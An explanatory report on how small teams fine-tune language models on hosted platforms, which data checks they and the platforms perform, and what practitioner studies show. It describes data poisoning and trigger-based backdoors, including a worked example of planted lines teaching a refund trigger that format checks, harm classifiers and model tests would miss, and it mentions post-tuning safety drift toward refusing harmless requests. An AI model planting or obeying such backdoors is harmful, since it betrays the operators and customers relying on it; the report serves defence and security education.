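# Unchecked training data and third-party platforms in fine-tuning by teams without security expertise

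## How a fine-tuning job runs and where data can be checked

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular task, house style or body of knowledge. A retailer might fine-tune a support assistant to answer the way its staff do, and a law firm might fine-tune a model to sort contracts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud services as the dominant place for fine-tuning and puts the number of models tuned through OpenAI's service alone in the hundreds of thousands.

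A fine-tuning platform is an outside service that receives a customer's examples, runs the training and often hosts the resulting model. The platform does nearly all of the engineering, but it does not determine what is in the examples, and the model learns from any outdated answers, private details or attacker-planted text they contain. Whether anyone catches these problems before training depends on how the job runs and who has the data at each stage.

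### What the training changes

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A fine-tuning job starts from a base model that already produces fluent text. In most cases, its maker has also trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using pairs of prompts and desired answers.

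The adjustment follows a quantity that engineers call the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over all tokens in the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the answer reads "You can return the item within fourteen days" and the base model gives "fourteen" a probability of 2%, that token adds about 3.9 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 60%, it adds about 0.5. The training program works out which direction lowers the loss for each weight and moves the weight slightly that way. It repeats this over the whole file, often more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch.

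The formula does not measure whether fourteen days is the right answer. The loss falls as the model learns to produce a sentence in the training data, whether that sentence is true or false.

Together AI, a platform for openly available models, explains in its guide *Data preparation* that only the answer counts towards the loss by default. The prompt still affects training because every probability in the formula depends on it. The model learns to give this answer after this kind of message, so an odd phrase in the customer's message can become a cue for a particular reply even though the phrase itself does not count towards the loss.

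Most teams now train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of retraining all the weights. They usually use a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and a threefold reduction in memory.

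LoRA appears to lose little quality compared with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found no difference between them on small and medium-sized datasets. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested both methods on four real customer datasets at the vendor Baseten, one of them from customer support. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 paired comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

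Because adapters leave the original weights unchanged, a single server can keep one base model and many customers' adapters in memory, which makes hosted fine-tuning cheap to offer. Adapters are also small files that people can easily share, whether or not somebody has tampered with them.

### One job, from old tickets to a live assistant

In a hypothetical example, five people with no security training run customer support for an online shop. They want an assistant that drafts replies, and they have 10,000 past tickets and an account with a hosted service.

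One of the five exports the tickets from the help-desk software. The customer's message becomes the prompt and the agent's reply becomes the answer. This is ordinary practice, and OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* suggests historical and logged data as sources. But strangers wrote half of the resulting training file, and former colleagues or an outsourced night shift may have written much of the rest.

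Whoever on the team is good with spreadsheets usually cleans the data. They remove signatures and duplicates, cut long threads into pairs, and may ask another AI model to polish the replies, which sends the tickets to a second outside company. Any of these edits can introduce an error, and a spreadsheet on a shared drive may not keep a useful record of who made it. In the better-equipped project that produced the datasets O'Neill and colleagues used, a model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the draft was revised and graded again until it passed a test built with the customer. The support team has no such evaluator and nobody to build one.

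The team then uploads the file to the platform, typically as JSONL, a text format with one example per line, and the platform holds a copy from then on. Starting the job takes little more than the file's identifier and the name of a base model. OpenAI's guide says a job can use as few as ten examples, and the guide's sample job, on ten lines about the weather, finished about 15 minutes after it was created. The job can run without anyone reading the data. The team can watch the training loss fall, but it falls whether the model is learning good answers or bad ones.

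Next, the team evaluates the model by measuring its loss on part of the file held back from training, say 1,000 tickets. This helps detect overfitting, where the model memorises its examples instead of learning from them. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss on held-back data began to worsen after about two epochs, while the models' general ability to follow instructions declined. Platforms call the held-back part a "validation file", but this test doesn't check whether the data is correct. The split shown in Together AI's guide takes the last tenth of the same file. If 3% of the tickets quote a returns policy that the shop has since dropped, roughly 3% of a random held-back portion will quote it too, and a model that has learned the old policy will score well on them. Test questions written separately, with answers from the current policy, would expose the error.

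At release, the team gets a model identifier and pastes it into the chat software, and customers start using the assistant. OpenAI keeps the versions from the last three epochs, so the team can go back to an earlier one, but all of them were trained on the same data.

New conversations accumulate and may become the next training file, which earlier checks did not cover. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this route, in which a provider keeps conversations with outsiders for later training and those outsiders can then query the resulting model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

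### Four layers of data validation

Data validation means any check of training data before use. It covers four different activities, so a team that has done only one can honestly say it validated its data.

A format check tests whether software can parse the file and find the fields it needs. Suppose the export labels a reply's author "agent" where the platform expects "assistant". Only the format check would stop this reply, because a person reading the tickets would find it correct, harmless and authentic.

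Checking quality means judging whether the model should imitate an answer. In a ticket from two years ago, an agent promises a customer 30 days for returns, but the shop now allows 14. The line parses, a filter for harmful material finds nothing, and the help-desk records confirm that a real agent sent the reply. Only someone who knows the current policy would catch the error, so the five support workers are better qualified to do this check than any security engineer.

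The content layer covers material that should not be in the file even if it is accurate. In one ticket, the agent solved the problem but repeated the customer's full card number. The ticket's format, correctness and origin are all in order. Content screening, which automatically classifies examples for harmful or forbidden material, can find such a line, but only if someone has included card numbers in what it looks for.

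Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it. For example, a line of training data might show a customer mentioning an unusual order code and the agent granting a refund that the policy allows. The line could read well, be accurate and contain nothing forbidden, yet have a ticket number that does not exist in the help-desk system because somebody added the line to the shared spreadsheet after the export. Forty such lines with the same order code could teach the model to associate the code with refunds, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

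Part of the provenance check is easy. The team can compute a cryptographic hash of the export, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it again before upload. Because cleaning changes the file, the team needs to compute a new hash and record who made the edits after each round. The NSA guidance also recommends a digital signature from whoever made the revision. However, a hash can't show whether the original data was safe. A malicious customer's ticket would still pass the provenance check because it is a genuine ticket.

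Checking quality takes the most time. At 30 seconds a ticket, reading all 10,000 takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. Reading a random sample of 300 takes two and a half hours, but how much it reveals depends on how common the problem is. If 50 lines are bad, the sample has about a 78% chance of including at least one of them; if ten are bad, the chance is about 26%. The reader must also recognise the bad line as bad. Sampling is a good way to find widespread mistakes like the old returns policy, but it is likely to miss a handful of planted lines, and experiments with tampered data suggest that small numbers can matter.

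### Recommended and enforced checks

A check is enforced if a job cannot start, or a model cannot be released, without passing it. Any other check is a recommendation, even if it is described as required in the manual.

Together AI's guide describes one optional check and one mandatory check. Before upload, the customer can run a local test to confirm that the text encoding is valid, every line parses, and the file is neither too short nor too large. The guide recommends this test as a way to avoid unnecessary charges. After upload, the platform's servers check the structure of the examples, including the order of speakers in a conversation, and mark a faulty file as invalid for fine-tuning. Both checks belong to the format layer, so the outdated returns policy, the card number and the planted refund would pass both.

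A team can enforce its own checks. Writing "read a sample before training" on an internal wiki is only a recommendation, which the five support workers will stop following when they get busy. To enforce the check, they can allow only a script's account to start jobs and have the script reject any file unless it has a matching hash and the name of a second reader. This works only as long as nobody can bypass the script by starting a job from the platform's website.

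An enforced check can still be a poor one. For example, a script can require a second reader's name without ensuring that that person read anything.

### Who sees the data and who holds the weights

Fine-tuning comes in three arrangements, and they differ in who could carry out a check at all.

| | Closed model, through its maker's service | Open-weight model, on a hosted platform | Own or rented machines |
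|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the training data | The team and the model's maker | The team and the platform | The team; on rented machines possibly the operator too |
| Who holds the tuned weights | The maker alone | The platform, and the team if it can download them | The team |
| Who could stop a bad file | The team or the maker | The team or the platform | The team alone |

In the closed arrangement, the customer sends data, receives an identifier and never has access to the weights. OpenAI has been the best-known provider, but it is leaving this business. *Deprecations*, its list of retirements, shows that organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since 7 May 2026, and that existing customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Models already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the model in the guide's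 sample job, are due to stop running on 23 October 2026. The customer therefore depends on the provider to keep the model available as well as to train it.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download. Many customers still tune such models on someone else's platform, and the support team would probably do the same if it started now. With these models, though, the customer may be able to download the tuned weights and run them elsewhere, or give them to a specialist for tests that need access to the model's internals.

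A team that fine-tunes on its own machines does not depend on a platform. Free tools have made this far easier. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, for example, gives simple instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines results with TRL, an open-source training library. The data can stay in-house, which protects privacy, but a team without security expertise must then do all the checking itself, since no outside server will reject a file.

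The customer also cannot confirm that a hosted platform trained the model as promised. A dishonest or compromised provider could train on altered data or implant hidden behaviour. Jin and colleagues propose that the provider record hashes of the intermediate states of training, and that the customer later pick random portions to be recomputed inside sealed hardware. This audit would establish that the platform trained the agreed model on the agreed file. It would not check whether the file's contents were correct, so a file containing the old returns policy would still pass.

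Sources disagree about who should check the data. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending hosted models against harmful training data, describes a scenario common in that research, in which users upload files that may contain harmful examples and the provider is fully responsible for safety. Under the NSA guidance, organisations that use third-party data should verify it themselves before taking it in. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since the paper deals with customers who might be attackers and the guidance with customers who might be victims. The support team does not clearly fit either description. If it assumes that the platform screens for bad answers, and the platform assumes that its customers know their own data, neither will check the tickets.

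### Five problems that need different checks

A July 2026 Mondaq commentary on Nigerian law distinguishes poisoned data, which someone has deliberately manipulated, from data that is only inaccurate or stale, which is a quality failure. People often call both "poisoned", but according to the commentary they require different investigations, legal analysis and repairs. The old returns policy requires a corrected file and a new training run, while a planted refund line also requires finding out who had access to the spreadsheet.

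Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change how a model behaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it by the attacker's control over part of the training data in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The text of an example doesn't reveal the attacker's intention, so checking where the example came from is more likely to detect poisoning than reading it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned examples in a large body of text may be very difficult. Ten thousand tickets are a small body by comparison, which helps, but a well-made poisoned example is just as hard to recognise in a small file.

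A backdoor is behaviour that a tampered model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. It can come from poisoned data, altered weights or a tampered adapter offered for download. The trigger can be a strange code word, but it can also be a long text template, a theme or a cue that carries over from one language to another, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary evaluation tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and a team's test questions are unlikely to contain it. Inspecting the tickets cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that some of these backdoors survive later fine-tuning, so the base model needs its own provenance check.

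Safety loss is a fall in a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, with or without an attacker. Li and colleagues treat it as one form of "safety alignment drift", which also includes models starting to refuse harmless requests. They distinguish it from a backdoor because it has no trigger and appears across a wide range of inputs. This makes it easier to test for than a backdoor. The team can give the base and tuned models the same harmful requests and compare their refusals. Checking the data helps less, since there may be no bad examples to find.

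Training data leaks when the finished model reproduces parts of its examples to people who should not see them. The card number in the ticket is the obvious case, and an attacker can try to extract it without access to the weights. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* considers an outsider who contributes a small share of the training examples and later sees only the deployed model's answers. The natural defence is to screen the content before upload, because deleting the ticket from the file after training does not change the weights. Researchers are working on ways to make a model unlearn particular examples, but the dependable course for a team of five is to take the model offline and train again from the base model.

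## What surveys and interviews show about who checks the data

The number of organisations that fine-tune is harder to establish than the number of fine-tuned models. The hundreds of thousands of models that Jin and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's service could belong to far fewer customers, since one team can run dozens of jobs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 219 practitioners in 23 countries for *What Makes a High-Quality Training Dataset for Large Language Models* and found that 92% used fine-tuning. But all of them already worked on language models, so the figure shows only that fine-tuning is routine among specialists. Neither number gives the share of organisations that fine-tuned a model in 2025 or 2026.

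Of the 219 respondents to Yu and colleagues' survey, 81% were algorithm specialists, 30% worked with data, and 30% had another role, such as business analyst or project manager (some chose more than one). The researchers recruited them through contacts at companies such as Microsoft, Huawei and DeepSeek, and by emailing 10,891 contributors to public code and model repositories. They discarded one reply because the person was not a professional in the field. A support worker who exports old tickets and uploads them to a platform would probably never have heard of the survey, and their reply might have been discarded too.

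Other researchers have also interviewed engineers, data scientists and security staff, and have relied on their own accounts of what they do. These interviews give only indirect evidence about teams without security expertise. If specialists at well-funded companies skip a check, a five-person support team may well skip it too, although the support team has some advantages the specialists lack.

### Whether companies defend their models

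Adversarial machine learning covers attacks on learning systems, including data poisoning and backdoors, and the defences against them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for an early study of how industry handles such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones.

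Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten of the 28 organisations chose data poisoning, the most common answer. None chose a supply-chain attack or a malicious provider recovering a customer's training data, even though ten bought machine learning as a service. Since each could name only one attack, this doesn't mean that nobody worried about suppliers. The sample probably makes industry look better prepared than it was, because 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none were start-ups.

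*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 15 practitioners at small European start-ups. The interviewers asked them to draw the path from raw data to finished model and then discuss where an attacker could interfere. Nine of the 14 who described their background had a doctorate, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Even so, seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers would have the motive or the ability, and four considered such attacks somebody else's responsibility. One practitioner, who worked on a product that let users upload images, knew that people might abuse the feature but did not consider poisoning a concern because there hadn't been much abuse yet.

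A 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues similarly found that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security. Later papers report different numbers of participants for this survey, with 83 in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) and 72 in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

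Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security. The gap is probably wider among practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for a toolbox that helps developers defend their models. Several people also looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or that the topic did not concern them. About half of the respondents rated their chance of suffering an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low.

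Two respondents reported actual poisoning. One gave almost no detail. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work. An outsourced support agent who suspects the new assistant will replace them would have the same motive.

The most common reason respondents gave for considering poisoning irrelevant to them, cited 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. In eight answers, respondents doubted that an attacker would bother. The argument about access may hold for a hospital that trains on its own clinical studies, but it fails for a team that trains on support tickets, because customers wrote half of the text.

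*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examines why models lacked defences against attacks. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on the freelancing site Upwork for 90-minute interviews. They avoided mentioning security while participants described their current projects, to see who would raise it unprompted. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none reported monitoring a running model for attacks. The reasons seemed to be that employers gave people little reason to learn about attacks, people could not judge their own risk, and company structures favoured other goals. The researchers did not try to measure how common each obstacle was.

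The 2026 comparison by Kakkad and colleagues is too small to update these figures. Twelve professionals answered its ten-minute online survey, some of them recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Separately, students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two security exercises that demonstrated poisoning and found them engaging. That finding is useful for teachers but is weak evidence about company practice.

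Among the professionals, those with a security education or security work experience tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035, respectively, where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link). A machine-learning background had no significant link with concern. However, the p-value for machine-learning work experience was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 12 people, one different answer could have changed that result.

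### What people do with the data before training

Researchers who ask about attackers can miss much ordinary checking. Three of the start-up practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed kept people in the loop without intending this as a defence. Similarly, a support worker who deletes strange tickets makes a poisoning attack slightly harder, but would probably answer "no" if asked whether they defend against poisoning. Studies of data work show more directly what happens to a training file.

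Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. All of them worked in areas where errors can hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and lending. 92% reported at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later on, and 45% reported two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The 92% figure doesn't measure how often people skip data checks, and only five participants worked mainly with language.

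In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked with data for language models, including fine-tuning data. Google has far more resources than most companies. All ten called data quality a challenge and judged it by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Most also wrote their own analysis code. Those who developed models said they did not look at the training data unless the model's output surprised them.

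Participants described these as their own habits, not as good practice, and suggested that colleagues probably used better tools. Interviews with ten people at one company can't show whether colleagues did. They do show that people may check data only by glancing at a few rows, even at a company with money, technical skill and a dedicated data team.

The results of the survey of 219 practitioners are more favourable. Only 11% said they did no quality assessment before training. Another 20% said their team did some but could not give details, either because they did not know them or because of company confidentiality. The remaining 69% described their methods. Reading by hand was the most common, at 62%, followed by numerical measures of quality at 51% and charts at 43%. One respondent said that fine-tuning sets are not very large, so the team reads a sample. These answers suggest that specialists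 do not usually train on data that nobody has looked at.

However, the assessments cover only part of what could be wrong with a file. None of the six methods on Yu and colleagues' list traces where an example came from or who changed it. In answer to a separate question about cleaning, 44% said they removed toxic material and 38% said they removed sensitive data. Quality checks therefore appear to be common among specialists and content checks less common, but the survey contains almost nothing about provenance checks.

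Respondents did care where data came from. Of the 18 characteristics of a good dataset they rated, reliability, which includes coming from a trustworthy source, scored highest at 4.71 out of 5. One said a data source should ideally be reliable already because validating a dataset is costly, which would mean trusting the source instead of checking the data. Timeliness scored lowest at 3.53, partly because some respondents would let the model look up current facts. That may be sensible for a model that can search a database, but a support team that trains on two-year-old tickets needs to put timeliness near the top.

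In 2026, checking data by hand was still common, and people still found it inadequate. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June, nine of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. An engineer who prepared driving data said that automatic checks missed some errors and that people could not inspect every example. The engineer's team therefore trained a first model on the data, ran it over all the examples, and treated an unusually high loss as a sign that an example was mislabelled.

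This method finds more mistakes than people could find by reading, but Gopinath and colleagues point out that it is circular, because the judging model learned from similar labels and misses the mistakes common in them. If the support team tried it, the method might catch an agent's one-off mistake but would probably miss the old returns policy, which appears often enough for the model to learn it.

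### Why checks stay weak

Practitioners and researchers have suggested several reasons for weak validation: nobody owns the task, nobody gets credit for it, there is no agreed standard, people lack the time or knowledge, or they trust the provider to have checked the data. Interviews can show that each of these exists somewhere. To show how much each one matters, researchers would need to compare similar teams that differ in, say, whether somebody owns the data, and then look at the files, which none of these studies did.

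The answers are also dated, because the security studies from 2020 to 2023 mostly predate the spread of hosted fine-tuning for language models. Kumar and colleagues gave general machine-learning services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples, and two thirds of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues used data sorted into categories. Self-reported answers are also uncertain because people who skip a check have a reason not to mention it.

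The explanation for weak checking with the broadest support is that nobody is responsible for it. Mink and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described unclear responsibility for defending models and little communication between machine-learning and security staff. One start-up participant called machine-learning security a concern for other teams. In the 2026 interviews, people could explain their own stage of the work, but nobody was responsible for the whole process, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Gopinath and colleagues call the link between divided ownership and weak checking an interpretation, not a causal finding. A team of five has no separate data department, so the gap in responsibility is more likely to be between the team and the platform.

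The evidence about rewards comes mainly from Sambasivan and colleagues, whose participants said directly that work on models brought publications, jobs and prestige. Improvements to data were hard to track, and clients in some markets were reluctant to pay for them. This shows that AI careers reward work on models over work on data, but the five support workers are not competing for research posts. A weaker version of the incentive may still apply to them, since a manager can see a working assistant but not the bad tickets that somebody removed.

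Participants in the same study also said that they often did data work under deadlines and tight budgets. Respondents to the 219-person survey complained 19 times that checking by hand was subjective or inefficient. How well time pressure explains a missing check depends on the size of the job. Nobody can read the billions of words that go into a base model, but a support team can read a sample of its tickets in an afternoon. Lack of time is a poor reason to skip a check that small, though it may well be the reason people give.

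Researchers have not agreed on a definition of data quality, according to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a literature survey that cites the 219-practitioner study. Some treat variety among the examples as part of quality, and others measure it separately. Practitioners report the same problem. Twenty-three comments in the 219-person survey were about the difficulty of measuring quality, and one of the Google participants said that people disagree about which data is good.

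But these people kept checking even without a standard, so the lack of one seems to better explain why their checks were informal than why a team would do none. A narrow task can also come with its own standard, such as the current returns policy for the support team.

For hosted fine-tuning, trust in the provider is the most important explanation, but it has the least evidence. One respondent told Kumar and colleagues that the organisation bought machine learning as a service and would "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Many security analysts in that study also assumed that popular toolkits from large companies had already been tested against attacks. A start-up participant reasoned that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although poisoned data could enter the start-up's own system through normal user uploads.

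Something similar happens inside a single company. One of the Google modellers told Qian and colleagues that "we assume that the data team has fixed everything". Fine-tuning customers may assume the same of a platform, but none of these researchers reported asking customers what they believed the platform had checked. The studies therefore only suggest that this assumption is why customers leave data unchecked. Whether the assumption would be wrong depends on what the platforms agree to do.

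### Whether missing expertise is the main problem

Before Mink and colleagues did their interviews, the usual explanation for missing defences was a lack of knowledge, and much of the evidence fits it. Only five of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about backdoors, one start-up participant thought of tampered software packages rather than anything a model could learn from its data. The freelancers' projects, compliance rules and training almost never required them to learn about attacks, and those who wanted to had to rely largely on research papers.

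Experts skip checks too, which suggests that expertise alone is not enough. The Google staff knew how language models work and still judged training data by scrolling through a spreadsheet. Most of the start-up participants had doctorates, yet nearly half of the sample doubted that anyone would attack them. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the Boenisch survey found no correlation between general education and security awareness.

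The objection is right about expertise in machine learning, which most of these people had, but weaker about expertise in security, which most of them lacked. In the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, people who reported knowing about attacks on machine learning were more worried about individual attacks, which agrees with the small 2026 survey. However, being worried about attacks doesn't mean that people check their data. The Microsoft team interviewed security staff as well as developers, and most of those organisations still prioritised ordinary threats such as phishing emails and malware.

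Requirements may matter more than either kind of knowledge. In the 2026 interviews, a participant who worked on foundation models, the large general-purpose models used as base models, said their company allowed data into training only if it met a list of legal conditions, such as a permissive licence or an explicit contract. The participant also said it was impossible to know which data is legal, so the company enforced a check that its staff could not carry out with certainty. This is one account from one company, but it contrasts with what Mink and colleagues found in interviews with freelancers, who were rarely required to consider attacks and rarely did.

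AI specialists also often lack knowledge of the subject their data describes. Sambasivan and colleagues found that 43% of their participants had experienced a cascade because AI developers made decisions about data in fields they did not understand. In a wildlife project in India, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The patrollers knew the area, but the developers consulted them only after releasing the model.

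The five support workers are closer to the patrollers than to the developers, which helps them judge quality, but their experience gives them no reason to ask whether every line in the spreadsheet came from the help desk.

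## What fine-tuning platforms say they check and promise

Fine-tuning platforms usually check the format of training data and sometimes check it for harmful content, but customers have no written assurance that anyone has looked for false answers or planted examples. Seven companies that offer or have offered hosted fine-tuning publish guides, contracts or security statements about it. None of them describes a search for poisoning or asks where a customer's data came from.

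These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised, but they can't show whether its checks work or whether it keeps its promises. "Not stated" in the tables below doesn't mean "no", because a company may run checks that it doesn't publish, since known thresholds are easier to evade.

### Which checks the platforms describe

OpenAI describes the most thorough test of the finished model. It assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm, hate, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. OpenAI still advises customers to run their own evaluations. It used to offer a hosted tool for this, called Evals, which it scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

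Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes screening the data before training and testing the model afterwards.

AWS's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* explains how to set up encryption keys, a private network and access roles before the job starts. These measures control who can reach the training file, but they would not detect whether the file is poisoned.

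The data company Databricks offered a script for checking the format of training data and estimating costs, according to its *Prepare data for Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)*. Customers ran the script separately before training, so the check was recommended, not required. They could also skip the upload and name a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Text written by strangers could then go into a model without anyone on the team opening the file.

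Tinker, a newer service from Thinking Machines Lab, leaves more of the work to the customer. It manages the hardware and supplies low-level functions, such as one for a single training step (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The customer writes the program that calls these functions, a simple Python script according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A team could add any checks it wanted to that script, but it would have to think of them itself.

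Fireworks, a platform for open-weight models, offers a similar arrangement. In *Secure Training*, the company explains that customers of its Training API turn their examples into tokens on their own machines and send them in batches. This option stores the least data with the platform, but it also gives the platform the fewest chances to notice a problem. Fireworks never receives the original file, so it can't reject the file before training. It could in principle screen the batches, because software can turn tokens back into text, but it doesn't mention doing so.

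In the table, "not stated" means that a company's guide or contract does not address the question. A dash means that the question is outside the subject of the documents.

| | Checks format | Screens the data's content | Tests the tuned model | Looks for poisoning or asks about provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, according to rejection messages that users have posted | Yes, in 13 categories | Not stated |
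| Microsoft (Azure) | — | Yes, in four categories | Yes, in the same four | Not stated |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Sets a format; check not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Together AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fireworks | — | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Databricks (managed service, now deprecated) | Optional script | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
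| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | — | Not stated, but a moderation service is among its subcontractors | Not stated | Not stated |

For Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) lists OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier for harmful text, among the services that may process customers' personal data. This suggests the company does some screening, but it doesn't explain whether it runs the classifier on training examples, the tuned model's answers or something else.

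### One file on two platforms

Suppose the five support workers upload the same 10,000 tickets to Together AI and to Azure. The file has the faults described earlier: the old returns policy, a customer's card number and 40 planted lines that link an unusual order code with refunds. It also has a ticket in which a customer threatens to hurt a courier, and another in which the export labelled the reply's author "agent".

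All 10,000 tickets pass Together AI's local check of encoding, parsing and file size. The server's structure check then finds the wrong label and gives the file the status "INVALID_FORMAT" with a description of the problem. The team corrects the label, uploads the file again and waits for the status "COMPLETED", but the file still contains the threat, the card number, the old policy and the planted lines.

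On Azure, an automatic evaluation checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails before training and Microsoft names the categories. The threat against the courier might be enough to fail the job. The team isn't charged for a failed job, so it loses only time. Once the team removes the ticket, training goes ahead. Azure then tests the tuned model in simulated conversations and blocks its deployment if it produces content in the same four categories too often.

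The second platform's extra checks are useful, because a support team would rarely think to test whether its assistant had become more willing to discuss self-harm. But the old policy and the planted refunds also passed these checks, and stricter thresholds wouldn't have caught them.

Finding these faults requires the shop's current policy and help-desk records, and the file contains neither. A harm classifier scores only the text it is given, so a genuine ticket and a forged one with the same wording get the same score.

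Testing the finished model doesn't solve this problem. Even if Azure's simulated conversation contained the unusual order code, the model would politely offer a refund, which belongs to none of the four categories. Those categories don't cover the card number either. OpenAI's 13 categories include sensitive data, but its test examines the model's answers and would detect the number only if the model repeated it.

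Azure's checks make more sense as a defence against customers who want a harmful model or have been careless with harmful text. Even then, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attacks that basic moderation of a dataset can't detect. To help a customer who is the victim of an attack, a platform could ask for information from outside the file, such as the current returns policy to compare answers with, or the hash of the original export. It could also report rare phrases that recur across many examples, which needs no outside information but would produce some false alarms. None of the seven companies describes any of these checks.

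### Rejections that users couldn't explain

OpenAI's guide describes its test of the finished model in some detail, but not its screening of training files. The evidence for the screening comes from customers on the company's developer forum, who quote a message that a file contains too many examples that violate usage policies, or that it attempts to create outputs that violate them.

Several users whose files OpenAI rejected tried to find the offending lines. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user ran every example through OpenAI's public Moderation API, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still refused the file. Another user, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, lowered the threshold for a flag to 0.001 and found nothing. The same dataset had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but OpenAI blocked it for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model the user tried. In *Fine-tuning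 blocked by moderation system*, a user removed 17 flagged examples out of 900 and got the same error.

One customer in a thread of the same name got a dataset accepted by cutting it from 120 lines to 15, including a few lines about politics that they removed by hand. That left less than a third of the 50 good examples OpenAI recommends starting with, and the customer had no explanation of what, if anything, was wrong with the other 105 lines.

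The safety test of the finished model has also caused problems. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed the test that the first had passed. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in the test. In 2026, another customer described three jobs in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. Training finished, but the safety test crashed with an internal error on every attempt, and the customer couldn't tell whether the resulting model was usable.

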